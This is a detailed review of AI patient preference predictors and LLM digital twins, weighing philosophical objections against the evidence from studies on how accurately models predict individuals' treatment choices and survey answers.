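Some critics would object to a population predictor even if it were highly accurate. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares using such a predictor to a puzzle in legal theory. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. Telling doctors that 80% of women like the stroke patient would refuse dialysis seems to give them the same kind of evidence. Sharadin concludes that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, they should worry us in hospitals too, and that if we can resolve the worry in one setting, we should be able to resolve it in the other.

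In a commentary on Sharadin's paper, the philosopher Stephen John denies that the worry arises because correlation doesn't establish cause. A doctor can use the fact that members of some religion tend to refuse a treatment without assuming that religion caused this patient's preference. John suspects that the worry has other sources, connected with autonomy. Funer and Hempeler describe one such concern, shared by several critics, that doctors should decide for reasons the patient would have endorsed. The stroke patient, for example, might refuse dialysis to spare her daughter months at her bedside. She might be offended to learn that her doctors had withheld it because she was 70, female and widowed.

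In *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (2022), Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler conclude that these criticisms give no reason to reject the proper use of a predictor. The best defence of this conclusion is that evidence about what a patient would choose is different from her reasons for choosing it. Her doctors need to find out whether she would refuse treatment, and her age can help them predict that even if she wouldn't consider it herself. Using a predictor doesn't imply that she wasn't free to choose otherwise, just as a prediction by her daughter wouldn't.

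This defence succeeds against the complaint about reasons. Doctors already use group statistics to estimate a patient's chance of survival, and few people think this disrespects the patient. The comparison with courts is also weaker than it seems, because a verdict blames someone and a prediction about dialysis doesn't. Verdicts also affect incentives, since a bus company that had to pay for every unexplained accident would have less reason to drive carefully.

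But the defence doesn't address which patients are predicted wrongly. Suppose 100 patients share the same traits, and 70 of them would refuse dialysis. A population predictor would predict refusal for all 100, so it would be right 70% of the time but wrong about all 30 who want treatment. Now suppose the patients' daughters are also right 70% of the time, whatever their mothers want. The daughters would correctly identify 21 of those 30. The two methods are equally accurate overall, but only asking the daughters gives patients with unusual wishes a chance of being predicted correctly.

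Real relatives can be worse than this at spotting exceptions. In the stroke study by Bryant and colleagues, they identified only one refusal out of five. So the objection is a reason to let specific evidence about a patient outweigh group statistics, but not to ignore those statistics when nobody knows anything about her wishes. Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 partly to supply specific evidence of this kind from the patient's own record. Another objection, that no prediction can amount to self-determination, would also apply to the P4.

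### Groups that the survey barely covers

A population predictor works worst for people who are rare in the survey and whose wishes differ from the majority's. One example is the Native American man with a PhD. A survey of 2,000 Americans might include a few dozen Native Americans, but hardly any would be highly educated men over 50. If it included ten such men and nine refused antibiotics, the true share who would refuse could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A model can get a steadier estimate by using data from larger groups, but this requires assuming that these men resemble other educated men or other Native Americans.

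Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that their indicator could not account for cultural and religious groups whose end-of-life wishes differ from those of the general public. In the Swiss data, only 13 of Meier and colleagues' 667 respondents were Italian speakers, and only 15% rated their health as fair or poor. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues warn that dropouts and unanswered questions may have left especially vulnerable people underrepresented. A model trained mostly on healthy people could therefore do worse for the seriously ill patients who are most likely to need it.

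Overall accuracy can hide this. If a model is right for 40% of a minority that makes up one patient in twenty, and for 72% of other patients, its overall accuracy is still 70.4%. To show the difference, researchers have to report accuracy separately for each group, with enough people in each for the figures to be reliable. Only six of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed explicitly addressed fairness. One of the six required a model's performance to differ by no more than 20% between groups. Most comparisons met that standard. The failures most often involved ethnicity, which the study's researchers attributed to having too few participants from some ethnic groups.

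Leaving sensitive traits out of a model doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Most people would accept a blood transfusion to save their life, but most Jehovah's Witnesses refuse one on religious grounds. A model that leaves out religion would predict that a Witness wants the transfusion. Including religion would make the prediction right for most Witnesses, but could lead doctors to withhold blood from one who had privately decided to accept it.

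## Does a patient's own record improve the prediction?

The stroke patient left no instructions about dialysis, but she probably left other evidence of what she would want. There may be years of emails to her daughter, doctors' notes about treatments she accepted or refused, and comments on news stories about people on life support. A population predictor ignores all of this. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed the P4 to make use of it. They list several kinds of data that it could learn from:

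- text that the patient wrote, such as emails and social media posts, along with past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, collected during a check-up or in a waiting room
- choices from specially designed experiments, perhaps in the form of a phone game, in which the patient repeatedly gives up one thing to get another
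- answers from relatives and friends about what the patient would want, probably collected after the patient loses capacity.

The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want the decision to be made, and how certain she is and how strongly she feels about each. For example, it might predict that the stroke patient would slightly prefer to refuse dialysis but would care much more about her daughter having the final say. Her doctors would then have a reason to follow the daughter's decision even if the daughter chose dialysis.

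### Fine-tuning and prompting

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, that developers set by training the model on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller collection, in this case the patient's record, which makes the model more likely to produce text like hers. Developers can give some documents more influence by training on them more times. For example, they could train on her medical questionnaires five times and her shopping history once.

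The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put the record in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that an interview fits in a prompt but that years of messages and posts would probably be too long. Length is less of a problem now, because some models accept a million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) and a search program can select the relevant passages first. Fine-tuning can use a record of any length, but it blends the documents together in the model's parameters. According to Marchegiani, there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular document.

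Earp and colleagues proposed fine-tuning, but by April 2026 they had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They describe the Swiss model by Starke and colleagues as similar to a P4, although it uses different machine-learning methods. Most language-model tests have put information about the patient in the prompt, so these tests are evidence about whether a record helps, but not about whether fine-tuning on old emails would work.

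### A test on real people

A much-quoted figure of 86.7% comes from a Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people aged 40 and over trained ACPAgent, a system built on the language model GPT-4o. Participants selected the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

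Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but they gave this verdict after reading the agent's argument. Sim and colleagues found that the agent matched the participants' own first choices 56 times (74.7%). In nine of the 19 mismatches, participants said they agreed with the agent anyway. Kenny Choo, who led the team, warned in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating 86.7% as a measure of success, since people may go along with an agreeable model. Choosing the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 times, three fewer than the agent. With so few choices, the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to 83%, so its lead of three is weak evidence that it predicts better than the most common answer does.

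The agent may have done little more than repeat participants' earlier answers. From the second scenario onwards, its prompt included the participant's responses from the previous round. In 57 of those 60 cases, its recommendation matched the participant's previous choice.

| Predictor, second to fifth scenarios | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Most common choice in each scenario | 41 |
| The participant's previous choice | 43 |
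| ACPAgent | 44 |

The agent predicted poorly when people changed their answers. Six participants wanted resuscitation in a scenario where they had incurable cancer but felt fairly well, then refused it in the next scenario, where chemotherapy had left them bedbound. The agent still recommended resuscitation for five of them.

### Tests on synthetic patients

Other researchers have used discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between pairs of options that differ in several ways. For example, one cancer treatment might offer longer survival, while another costs less and causes fewer health problems. Researchers can use a person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature.

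In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the real responses of people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 saw each patient's answers to 28 questions and predicted the answers to 20 others. It was right 70.5% of the time, and 69.9% when the researchers picked the 28 questions at random. Guessing would have been right about half the time. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 also did better when a question's two options differed more noticeably.

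The researchers call this accuracy comparable to that of surrogates, but no surrogate took the same test. A follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), describes earlier results of about 70% as predictions of average choices, based on patients with similar preferences. If all the patients want much the same things, a model can do well by learning what patients in general want, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict an individual's choices.

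The follow-up used 605 synthetic patients with more varied preferences, based on a study of real patients' decisions about kidney transplants. Each patient chose between two kidneys six times. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted one of the six choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one other choice by the same patient, 78.2% after seeing three and 80.0% after seeing five.

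GPT-4 therefore predicted correctly for about 27 more of the 605 patients when it was given five previous choices instead of one. It was already fairly accurate with one choice, probably because most people want a kidney that comes soon and lasts a long time. A test with no previous choices would show how much of the 75.5% accuracy depended on information about the patient. GPT-4's average stated confidence was about 76% with one choice and 79% with three or five, close to its actual accuracy. This is encouraging, but matching averages are not enough to show that the model is well calibrated.

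Synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones. The statistical model that generated the kidney patients gives each patient a fixed set of weights, adds up the value of each option and calculates the probability of each choice. Random variation can make these patients' choices inconsistent, but they never misread the question or change their minds halfway through. So the two studies show that a language model can use some choices to predict others, but they don't measure how accurately it would predict a real person's choices.

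In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues invented 50 incapacitated patients, wrote five profiles of each one's values in different formats, and asked language models to recommend treatments. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest when the values were written as short free-text narratives. The experts could judge whether a recommendation fitted the profile, but the study did not measure accuracy because there were no real patients' choices to compare the recommendations with.

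### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is always either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's record contains information that bears directly on the decision, her family and doctors should look at it themselves. If it doesn't, the P4 has to rely on patterns the underlying model learned from other people. It would then be a population predictor that looks personal and may even sound like the patient.

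Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long written conversation about the right to die, she told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its answer wouldn't show that she had written this recently, seriously and to someone she trusted, which is why the message is convincing. The P4 would also produce an answer if Alice had never written about illness, religion or anything else relevant.

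In a third version of the case, Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She often repeated this view, but had lately begun to doubt it. She told only one friend about her doubts and kept expressing the old view to her family. A fine-tuned model would probably predict that she wanted life support, because she expressed the old view in most of her messages.

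Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead of a P4. The retriever would search the record for relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into evidence for and against treatment. Relatives and doctors would decide what the passages mean. Marchegiani accepts that this would expose more private information than a P4, and that it would leave families without a clear answer when the evidence conflicts.

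The Singapore results support the claim that a P4 may be unnecessary, since a doctor who read each participant's previous answer would have predicted the next one almost as well as the agent did. But Marchegiani's argument doesn't account for records that are informative only when the answers are considered together. Suppose the stroke patient had once answered 28 questions about trading survival against independence and cost, none of which mentioned dialysis. No single answer would settle whether she would want dialysis, but the whole set might show that she would give up many months of life to avoid depending on others. A retriever would give her daughter the 28 answers, and the daughter would have to find that pattern herself.

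Marchegiani could reply that the daughter should read these answers because they are directly relevant. The model could still help, because it may be better than she is at working out what they imply. The GPT-4 studies suggest that a language model can do at least some of this. A conventional statistical model might do it as well, and could show the family how much weight the patient gave to each consideration.

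The dilemma is more convincing when the record consists of old emails and posts, the kind of data that distinguishes the P4 from a questionnaire. Even then, developers could combine the two approaches by retrieving the relevant passages, putting them in a prompt and asking for a prediction that cites them. In their 2026 replies to critics, published a month before Marchegiani's paper, Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. It might cite an email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Relatives would need to see the actual email, because a language model can make one up.

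### Technical objections

Nathaniel Sharadin, who compared population predictors to bare statistics in court, has a different objection to the P4. He points out that a model's answers often depend on features of the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as its politeness or wording. If one doctor asks whether the stroke patient would want dialysis and another asks whether she would want a machine to keep her alive, they might get opposite answers.

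Earp and colleagues agree that this is an important problem, but reply that developers can test different wordings systematically, combine the answers to several versions of a question, and train the people who will use the system. They add that wording affects people's answers too. Combining answers would make the predictions more stable, but not necessarily more informative. If half the wordings produce a "yes" and half produce a "no", the doctors need to know that because the model has no clear prediction.

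In the kidney study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes made predictions about the wrong question, and the researchers revised the prompt until this stopped. Such revisions are reasonable, but they can inflate the reported accuracy if researchers test the final prompt on the same patients they used to improve it.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the researchers behind the Swiss model, also worry that even after fine-tuning, a language model might give the answer most common in its original training data instead of the patient's own. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on technical choices, such as how many of the model's layers developers retrain and how many times they train it on the patient's record. They say only testing can show how well the approach works.

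The best test would score the model separately on people whose choices differ from the majority's. In the Singapore study, 22 of the 75 choices differed from the most common answer for that scenario. ACPAgent matched 12 of them, while always predicting the most common answer would have missed all 22. It also got nine of the other 53 wrong. So the agent responded to individuals, but it usually had their answer to a similar question from a few minutes earlier, and old emails would be much weaker evidence than that.

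Some critics doubt that the right data exist. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Bioethics Today, 2024), Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues question whether even the best data would lead to accurate predictions. They imagine a family wondering whether their mother's Facebook posts from three years ago, in which she usually looked happy, have any bearing on whether she would want dialysis. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could use interviews and questionnaires instead, and that people also present themselves in a flattering way when planning their care.

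Healthy people may also be wrong about what they will want when they are ill, and according to the Bioethics Today article, a successful algorithm would reproduce their mistakes. This is a fair objection, but it applies equally to advance directives and to relatives' memories of what the patient said.

Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. For instance, it should not predict that a patient would refuse an intravenous drip merely because she was terrified of needles. This may make the P4 a better guide to treatment, but it also makes it harder to test. If the model predicts "yes" and the patient says "no", researchers would have to decide whether the model was wrong or the patient was acting out of fear.

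### How accurate would a P4 have to be?

Surrogates are usually reported to be 68% accurate, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and a rule that always predicts the most common choice can do about as well as they do. Earp and colleagues therefore set the bar too low in 2024 when they wrote that a P4 would only have to be "somewhat more accurate" than surrogates, whose accuracy "seems to hover around chance".

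Critics replied that a small improvement would not justify the resources needed to protect the data, regulate the system and train clinicians, or the time patients would have to spend on it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a P4 should be demonstrably more accurate than surrogates if doctors are to use it to question surrogates' judgments or settle disagreements between them.

In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it greatly improves accuracy, and they would welcome a formal cost-benefit analysis. But they argue that a P4 could be useful even if it were only as accurate as relatives. It might work faster, draw on more recent information and make relatives feel less alone with the decision. It would also help patients with no suitable surrogate. Each additional use might be cheap once the system existed, and much of the technology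 will be developed for other purposes anyway.

The required accuracy therefore depends on what the P4 would replace. For a patient with no relatives or friends, it would only have to beat a population predictor by enough to justify the extra cost and intrusion. If doctors wanted to use it to overrule the stroke patient's daughter, it would have to be better than daughters are at predicting this kind of decision, including for patients with unusual wishes. The Singapore study did not compare the agent with relatives, and the GPT-4 studies had no real patients, so none of them can establish that a P4 would meet this second standard.

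Earp and colleagues also suggest that an interview about medical preferences might produce a model with about 85% accuracy, which they say would be much better than most surrogates. They take this figure from the study by Park and colleagues, where it is a normalised accuracy; the model matched roughly 68% of the participants' answers. Surrogates usually score about the same, but the comparison means little because the study's questions were about social attitudes and often had more than two possible answers.

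### Would advance directives be a better investment?

The philosopher Heidi Mertes calls the P4 a detour and argues that helping people write advance directives would be simpler. Marchegiani also considers directives the best option when patients are willing to complete them.

Earp and colleagues reply that health systems have promoted directives for decades with limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. Directives also go out of date and can't cover every situation, whereas a P4 could apply a patient's preferences to circumstances nobody foresaw.

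This is a good reason to look for alternatives, but many of the same problems would affect a P4. Earp and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that people might not fill in its questionnaires, just as they don't fill in directives. Doctors who can't find a directive, or who ignore it, might not use a prediction either. The studies that measured accuracy used answers to questions about values or treatment, not emails or posts. A patient who answers dozens of questions about treatment for a P4 has done much of the work of writing a directive.

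The two approaches could also be combined by letting a P4 draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it, a proposal that Earp and colleagues mention. The stroke patient could have read a prediction that she would refuse dialysis and crossed it out. This would solve the problem of checking the prediction and produce a statement she had approved. But participants in the Singapore study often came to agree with an agent that had contradicted them, so patients should answer the most important questions before they see a draft.

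### Use in hospitals

No hospital appears to be using a P4 to help make decisions for real patients. In October 2025, Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reported on models that a researcher named Ahmad was developing with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The models used injury severity, medical history, previous medical choices and demographic information. Ahmad was testing them on past cases, and no patient had interacted with them. A spokesperson for UW Medicine, which runs the hospital, said considerable work remained before any launch. The eventual aim was to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do in hypothetical scenarios.

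More recent sources don't suggest that this has changed. The National University of Singapore is developing a "patient co-pilot", described in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, that would learn from a person's responses to scenarios and show which values lie behind each recommendation. The project is still a proof of concept. In October 2026, the National Academies' *Webinar Series* on AI in serious illness care covered tools that identify patients who may need palliative care, talk to patients directly or assist during appointments. Its description of the AI now entering such care does not mention preference predictors.

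## How closely do models built from interviews and surveys match one person's answers?

The best evidence on digital twins comes from outside medicine, where researchers can question people at length and then check the predictions. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours. It followed a script from an earlier study, the American Voices Project, which asks people to tell their life story and then covers family, work, health, money, religion and politics. The AI also asked about 80 follow-up questions of its own per interview. Participants then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire and played the economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

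The researchers gave a language model some information about each participant and told it to answer the survey as that person. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the majority baseline and retest agreement each method closed.

| Basis for the prediction | Agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
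| Random guessing | 35% | – |
| Most common answer (majority baseline) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

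Models given demographic facts, or a paragraph in which participants described themselves to a stranger, barely beat the majority baseline. Models given the interview closed half the gap between that baseline and the retest, and adding survey answers raised this to two thirds. These fractions are slightly too high, because a perfect model could score above the retest.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the others because the researchers trained it on other participants' records and their answers to the questions it would later predict. When they trained it on demographic facts instead of full records, it reached only 62.2%. A conventional statistical model that also learned from other participants' answers reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude with the interview and survey answers. So if researchers had surveyed enough people about dialysis, a conventional model might use the stroke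 patient's questionnaire answers as well as a language model could. A language model is more useful when no survey has covered the treatment, because it can make a prediction without other people's answers to the question.

The record and the test answers came from the same few weeks, often the same sitting. That probably helped the models, since a passing mood can affect all the answers a person gives in one session. When the researchers scored the predictions against answers from two weeks later, agreement fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for interviews plus surveys, and from 69.4% to 68.5% for interviews alone. The lower figures are more relevant to patients, whose records would usually be much older than the decision.

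### What the interviews gave away

Some survey questions nearly repeated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked while they were growing up. Park and colleagues removed 27 of these from the test. With them included, the interview-based model would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

Even after this, participants had stated the answer to about 10% of the remaining questions in their interviews and implied the answer to another 31%. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which made it easy to predict that they had no supervisor at work. Participants had stated or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes.

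Participants' other survey answers stated or implied the answer to 55% of the questions. For example, when a model had to predict whether a participant thought sex before marriage was wrong, it could see what they had said about sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16.

The predictions are still legitimate, because a personalized predictor should work out what someone thinks from related things they have said. The interviews also gave the model a five-point advantage over demographics on questions whose answers were neither stated nor implied in them. But the results apply to records that cover the same subjects as the questions. The interviewer asked about health and medical care but not about life support, so the study can't show how well such an interview would predict treatment choices.

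### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire measured five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample's average score for everyone gave an average error of 0.65 points, and a model with only demographic facts did no better. The error was 0.57 with interviews and 0.47 with interviews and surveys, while participants' retest scores differed from their first scores by 0.30. Interviews and surveys together therefore closed about half the gap between the 0.65 error and the retest difference, somewhat less than on the social survey.

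The correlations of 0.73 for demographics and 0.86 for interviews and surveys are less impressive than they look. They are profile correlations, so a model can score well just by predicting that people are more agreeable than neurotic, which is true of most people.

Interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games. The researchers converted each choice to a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice in each game gave an average error of 0.28. Predictions based on demographics had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.28 for interviews and 0.29 for interviews and surveys combined. Participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between their first and second rounds. The fine-tuned model had an error of 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

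One reason for the failure is that the interviews contained almost nothing relevant. No participant said how they would play, and the transcripts offered some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The models also chose the most profitable option more often than people do. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without capturing how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake. Similarly, a patient might tell an interviewer that she hates depending on others but accept months of dependence when the alternative is death.

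### The 85% figure

The first version of the study, released in 2024, became known for reporting that interview-based twins were 85% accurate, which was a normalised accuracy. On the current figures, the majority baseline, which uses no information about the individual, has a normalised accuracy of about 75% (59.3 / 79.5). The 85% score is only about 10 percentage points higher.

The 2024 version used an older model, GPT-4o. On the current set of questions, which leaves out the 27 near-duplicates, GPT-4o matched 65.6% of participants' answers when given their interviews, for a normalised accuracy of 83%. With only demographic facts it matched 56.2%, three percentage points below the majority baseline. Interviews therefore looked good in the early results partly because they were compared with demographic predictions that were weak.

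Earp and colleagues' comparison with surrogates' 68% is also unfair because the 68% is not normalised. If patients gave the same answer to 80% of treatment questions when asked again, the surrogates' normalised accuracy would also be 85% (68 / 80). In a fair test, surrogates and models would predict the same people's answers to the same questions.

### The mega-study

*Twin-2K-500* built its models from participants' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, values, reasoning and spending. The models reached 88% normalised accuracy on questions the researchers had held back. The researchers did not compare them with models given only demographic facts, so it was unclear how much the long survey had contributed.

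Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. In the table, accuracy is the distance measure, which gives partial credit for near misses, and the correlation is across people.

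| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The full record did help the twins rank people, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak. If participants' answers to a question were spread evenly around the average, a twin with this correlation would put someone on the correct side of the average only about 56% of the time.

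The two measures can diverge because a model may rank people correctly while placing all of them too high or too low. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, and one given full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

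The researchers describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- They were not individual enough. Twins with full records gave answers closer to those of the same model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.
- They relied on stereotypes, and their answers were closer still to those of twins with only demographic facts.
- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
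- They had ideological leanings. The twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more accepting of hiring algorithms and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare.
- They were too rational and too well informed.

Zhang and Ma found examples of the last problem when they ran the original Twin-2K-500 questions on other models. When asked to estimate the number of African countries as a particular person would, twins running on one model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. A vaccine scenario tested omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, across five models. A medical predictor with the same flaw could miss patients who would refuse a treatment even when the odds favor it.

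### Why the two teams' results differ

Park and colleagues found that a rich record raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over demographics alone, while Peng and colleagues found almost no gain. The way they measured accuracy explains part of the difference. Giving partial credit for near misses makes differences between predictors look smaller. The 2024 version of Park's interview study also reported profile correlations, while Peng's mega-study reported correlations across people.

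But the measures can't explain all of the difference in results, because *Synthetic Personalities* used measures similar to the mega-study's and found a much larger effect. It tested twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. With one of the three models, using a person's full record raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over using no personal data, compared with 1.4 points in the mega-study. The average correlation across people was 0.59 at most.

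The difference probably comes mainly from the questions. The German researchers chose 183 test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the record. Only seven of these concerned attitudes, values or personality, and many were about work, housing, income or migration, where one answer can largely determine another. The mega-study's questions were about topics not covered in the record. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the full records and actual answers of up to 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Better prompting would not have fixed this, because the records contained little information about the new questions.

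A model can also do better on a well-known study because its training data included the results. In one of the new experiments, people tended to keep the default option, but the twins did not. In a classic experiment on the same effect, the twins showed it strongly, probably for this reason. The General Social Survey is also public and widely discussed, so models may have learned how Americans typically answer it. That would help them reach the majority baseline but not determine what a particular participant had said.

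The choice of language model seems to matter least. In the study by Park and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised agreement by about four points whether the model was given interviews or demographics, so the interviews' advantage barely changed, from 9.4 points to 9.0. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and obtained a correlation of at most 0.23. So far, switching to better models has improved predictions about people in general more than it has improved how well models use information about one person.

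Park and colleagues repeated some of the mega-study's tests on their own data and got more encouraging results. For 200 participants, they compared each twin's answers with the person's and with those of a generic model that had no personal data. Twins with only demographics matched the generic model 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. These twins also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a demographic stereotype, and they showed almost no political lean, but they were still too rational in the economic games.

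These repeats show that a detailed record can overcome several of the distortions when it covers the right subjects. The researchers again used questions from the General Social Survey, so the results don't show that the same twins would have done well in the mega-study. The mega-study is the more worrying precedent for someone building a P4, because a doctor would often need to ask about a treatment and a prognosis that the patient had never discussed.

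### How much of a record does a model need?

Longer records improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, agreement on the social survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, equivalent to about 24 minutes of conversation, kept roughly three quarters of the full interview's advantage over the majority baseline.

*Synthetic Personalities* added survey answers to the record in four equal batches. Accuracy was on average 5.2 percentage points higher with all 728 answers than with basic demographics alone, and nearly all of this gain came from the second and third batches. The researchers first added the questions on which people's answers varied most, expecting these to be the most informative. Adding questions in random order worked just as well, perhaps because a question that divides the population can still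 be irrelevant to the one the model has to answer.

The relevance of a person's recorded answers seems to matter more than the length of the record. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of answers related to personality predicted people's responses to a personality test nearly as well as the full record did. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), Deng, Ye and Candogan found that a selection worked better than the full record. They had a small language model predict whether people would buy certain products at the price shown. With the full record, the model was right 57% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The researchers then used the choices of 20 other people to find out which answers were useful and how the model should apply them. They kept seven answers, four about restraint in spending and three about wanting distinctive brands. With these and a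 written rule for using them, the model was right 62% of the time for new people and new products.

Larger models given the full record did not clearly beat this, but 62% is still far below the participants' retest agreement of 85%, and the test involved only 30 people. The rule's main attraction for medicine is that a family could see which answers led to a prediction. That would partly answer Marchegiani's complaint that the evidence behind a P4's predictions is hidden. However, the researchers needed other people's choices to discover the rule.

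Evidence on the best format is mixed. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the models relied more on what people said than on how they said it. Peng and colleagues also found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record. But in *Synthetic Personalities*, all three models were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a narrative summary of the full record. The difference ranged from less than one point to about ten, depending on the model.

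Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's record into three parts: their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. For 100 participants in the Twin-2K-500 data, the sorted record beat the raw one by about 1.2 percentage points on each of two models. Almost all the benefit came from the part about values. Letting the summarising model draw bolder inferences didn't help. The gain was largest on questions about buying products, which made up a third of the test. When the researchers gave all 17 tasks equal weight, the overall gain remained statistically significant on only one of the two models.

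None of these formats would make up for a record that lacked the relevant information. A hospital with 20 minutes to interview a patient would probably do better to ask what she values in life and what she fears about illness than to collect years of her messages on other subjects.

### Which people do models predict badly?

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In the study by Park and colleagues, the model given only demographics was 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. Interviews and survey answers reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in the participants' own retest agreement. They also narrowed the gap between education levels from 6.9 to 2.7 points. This suggests that detailed records can make predictions fairer by reducing a model's reliance on stereotypes.

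Some gaps between groups widened, however. Using interviews alone increased the gap between racial groups from 1.8 to 3.6 points, and using the full record increased the gap between people who attended religious services more and less often. Only 2.3% of the sample lacked a high-school diploma, compared with a target of 10.6%, and everyone had completed a two-hour interview in English. People who would struggle with such an interview, including many who are old or ill, may be harder to predict.

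Even within a group, models can be less accurate for people with unusual traits. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. Few tests have used this kind of everyday writing, which Earp and colleagues hoped a P4 could learn from. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

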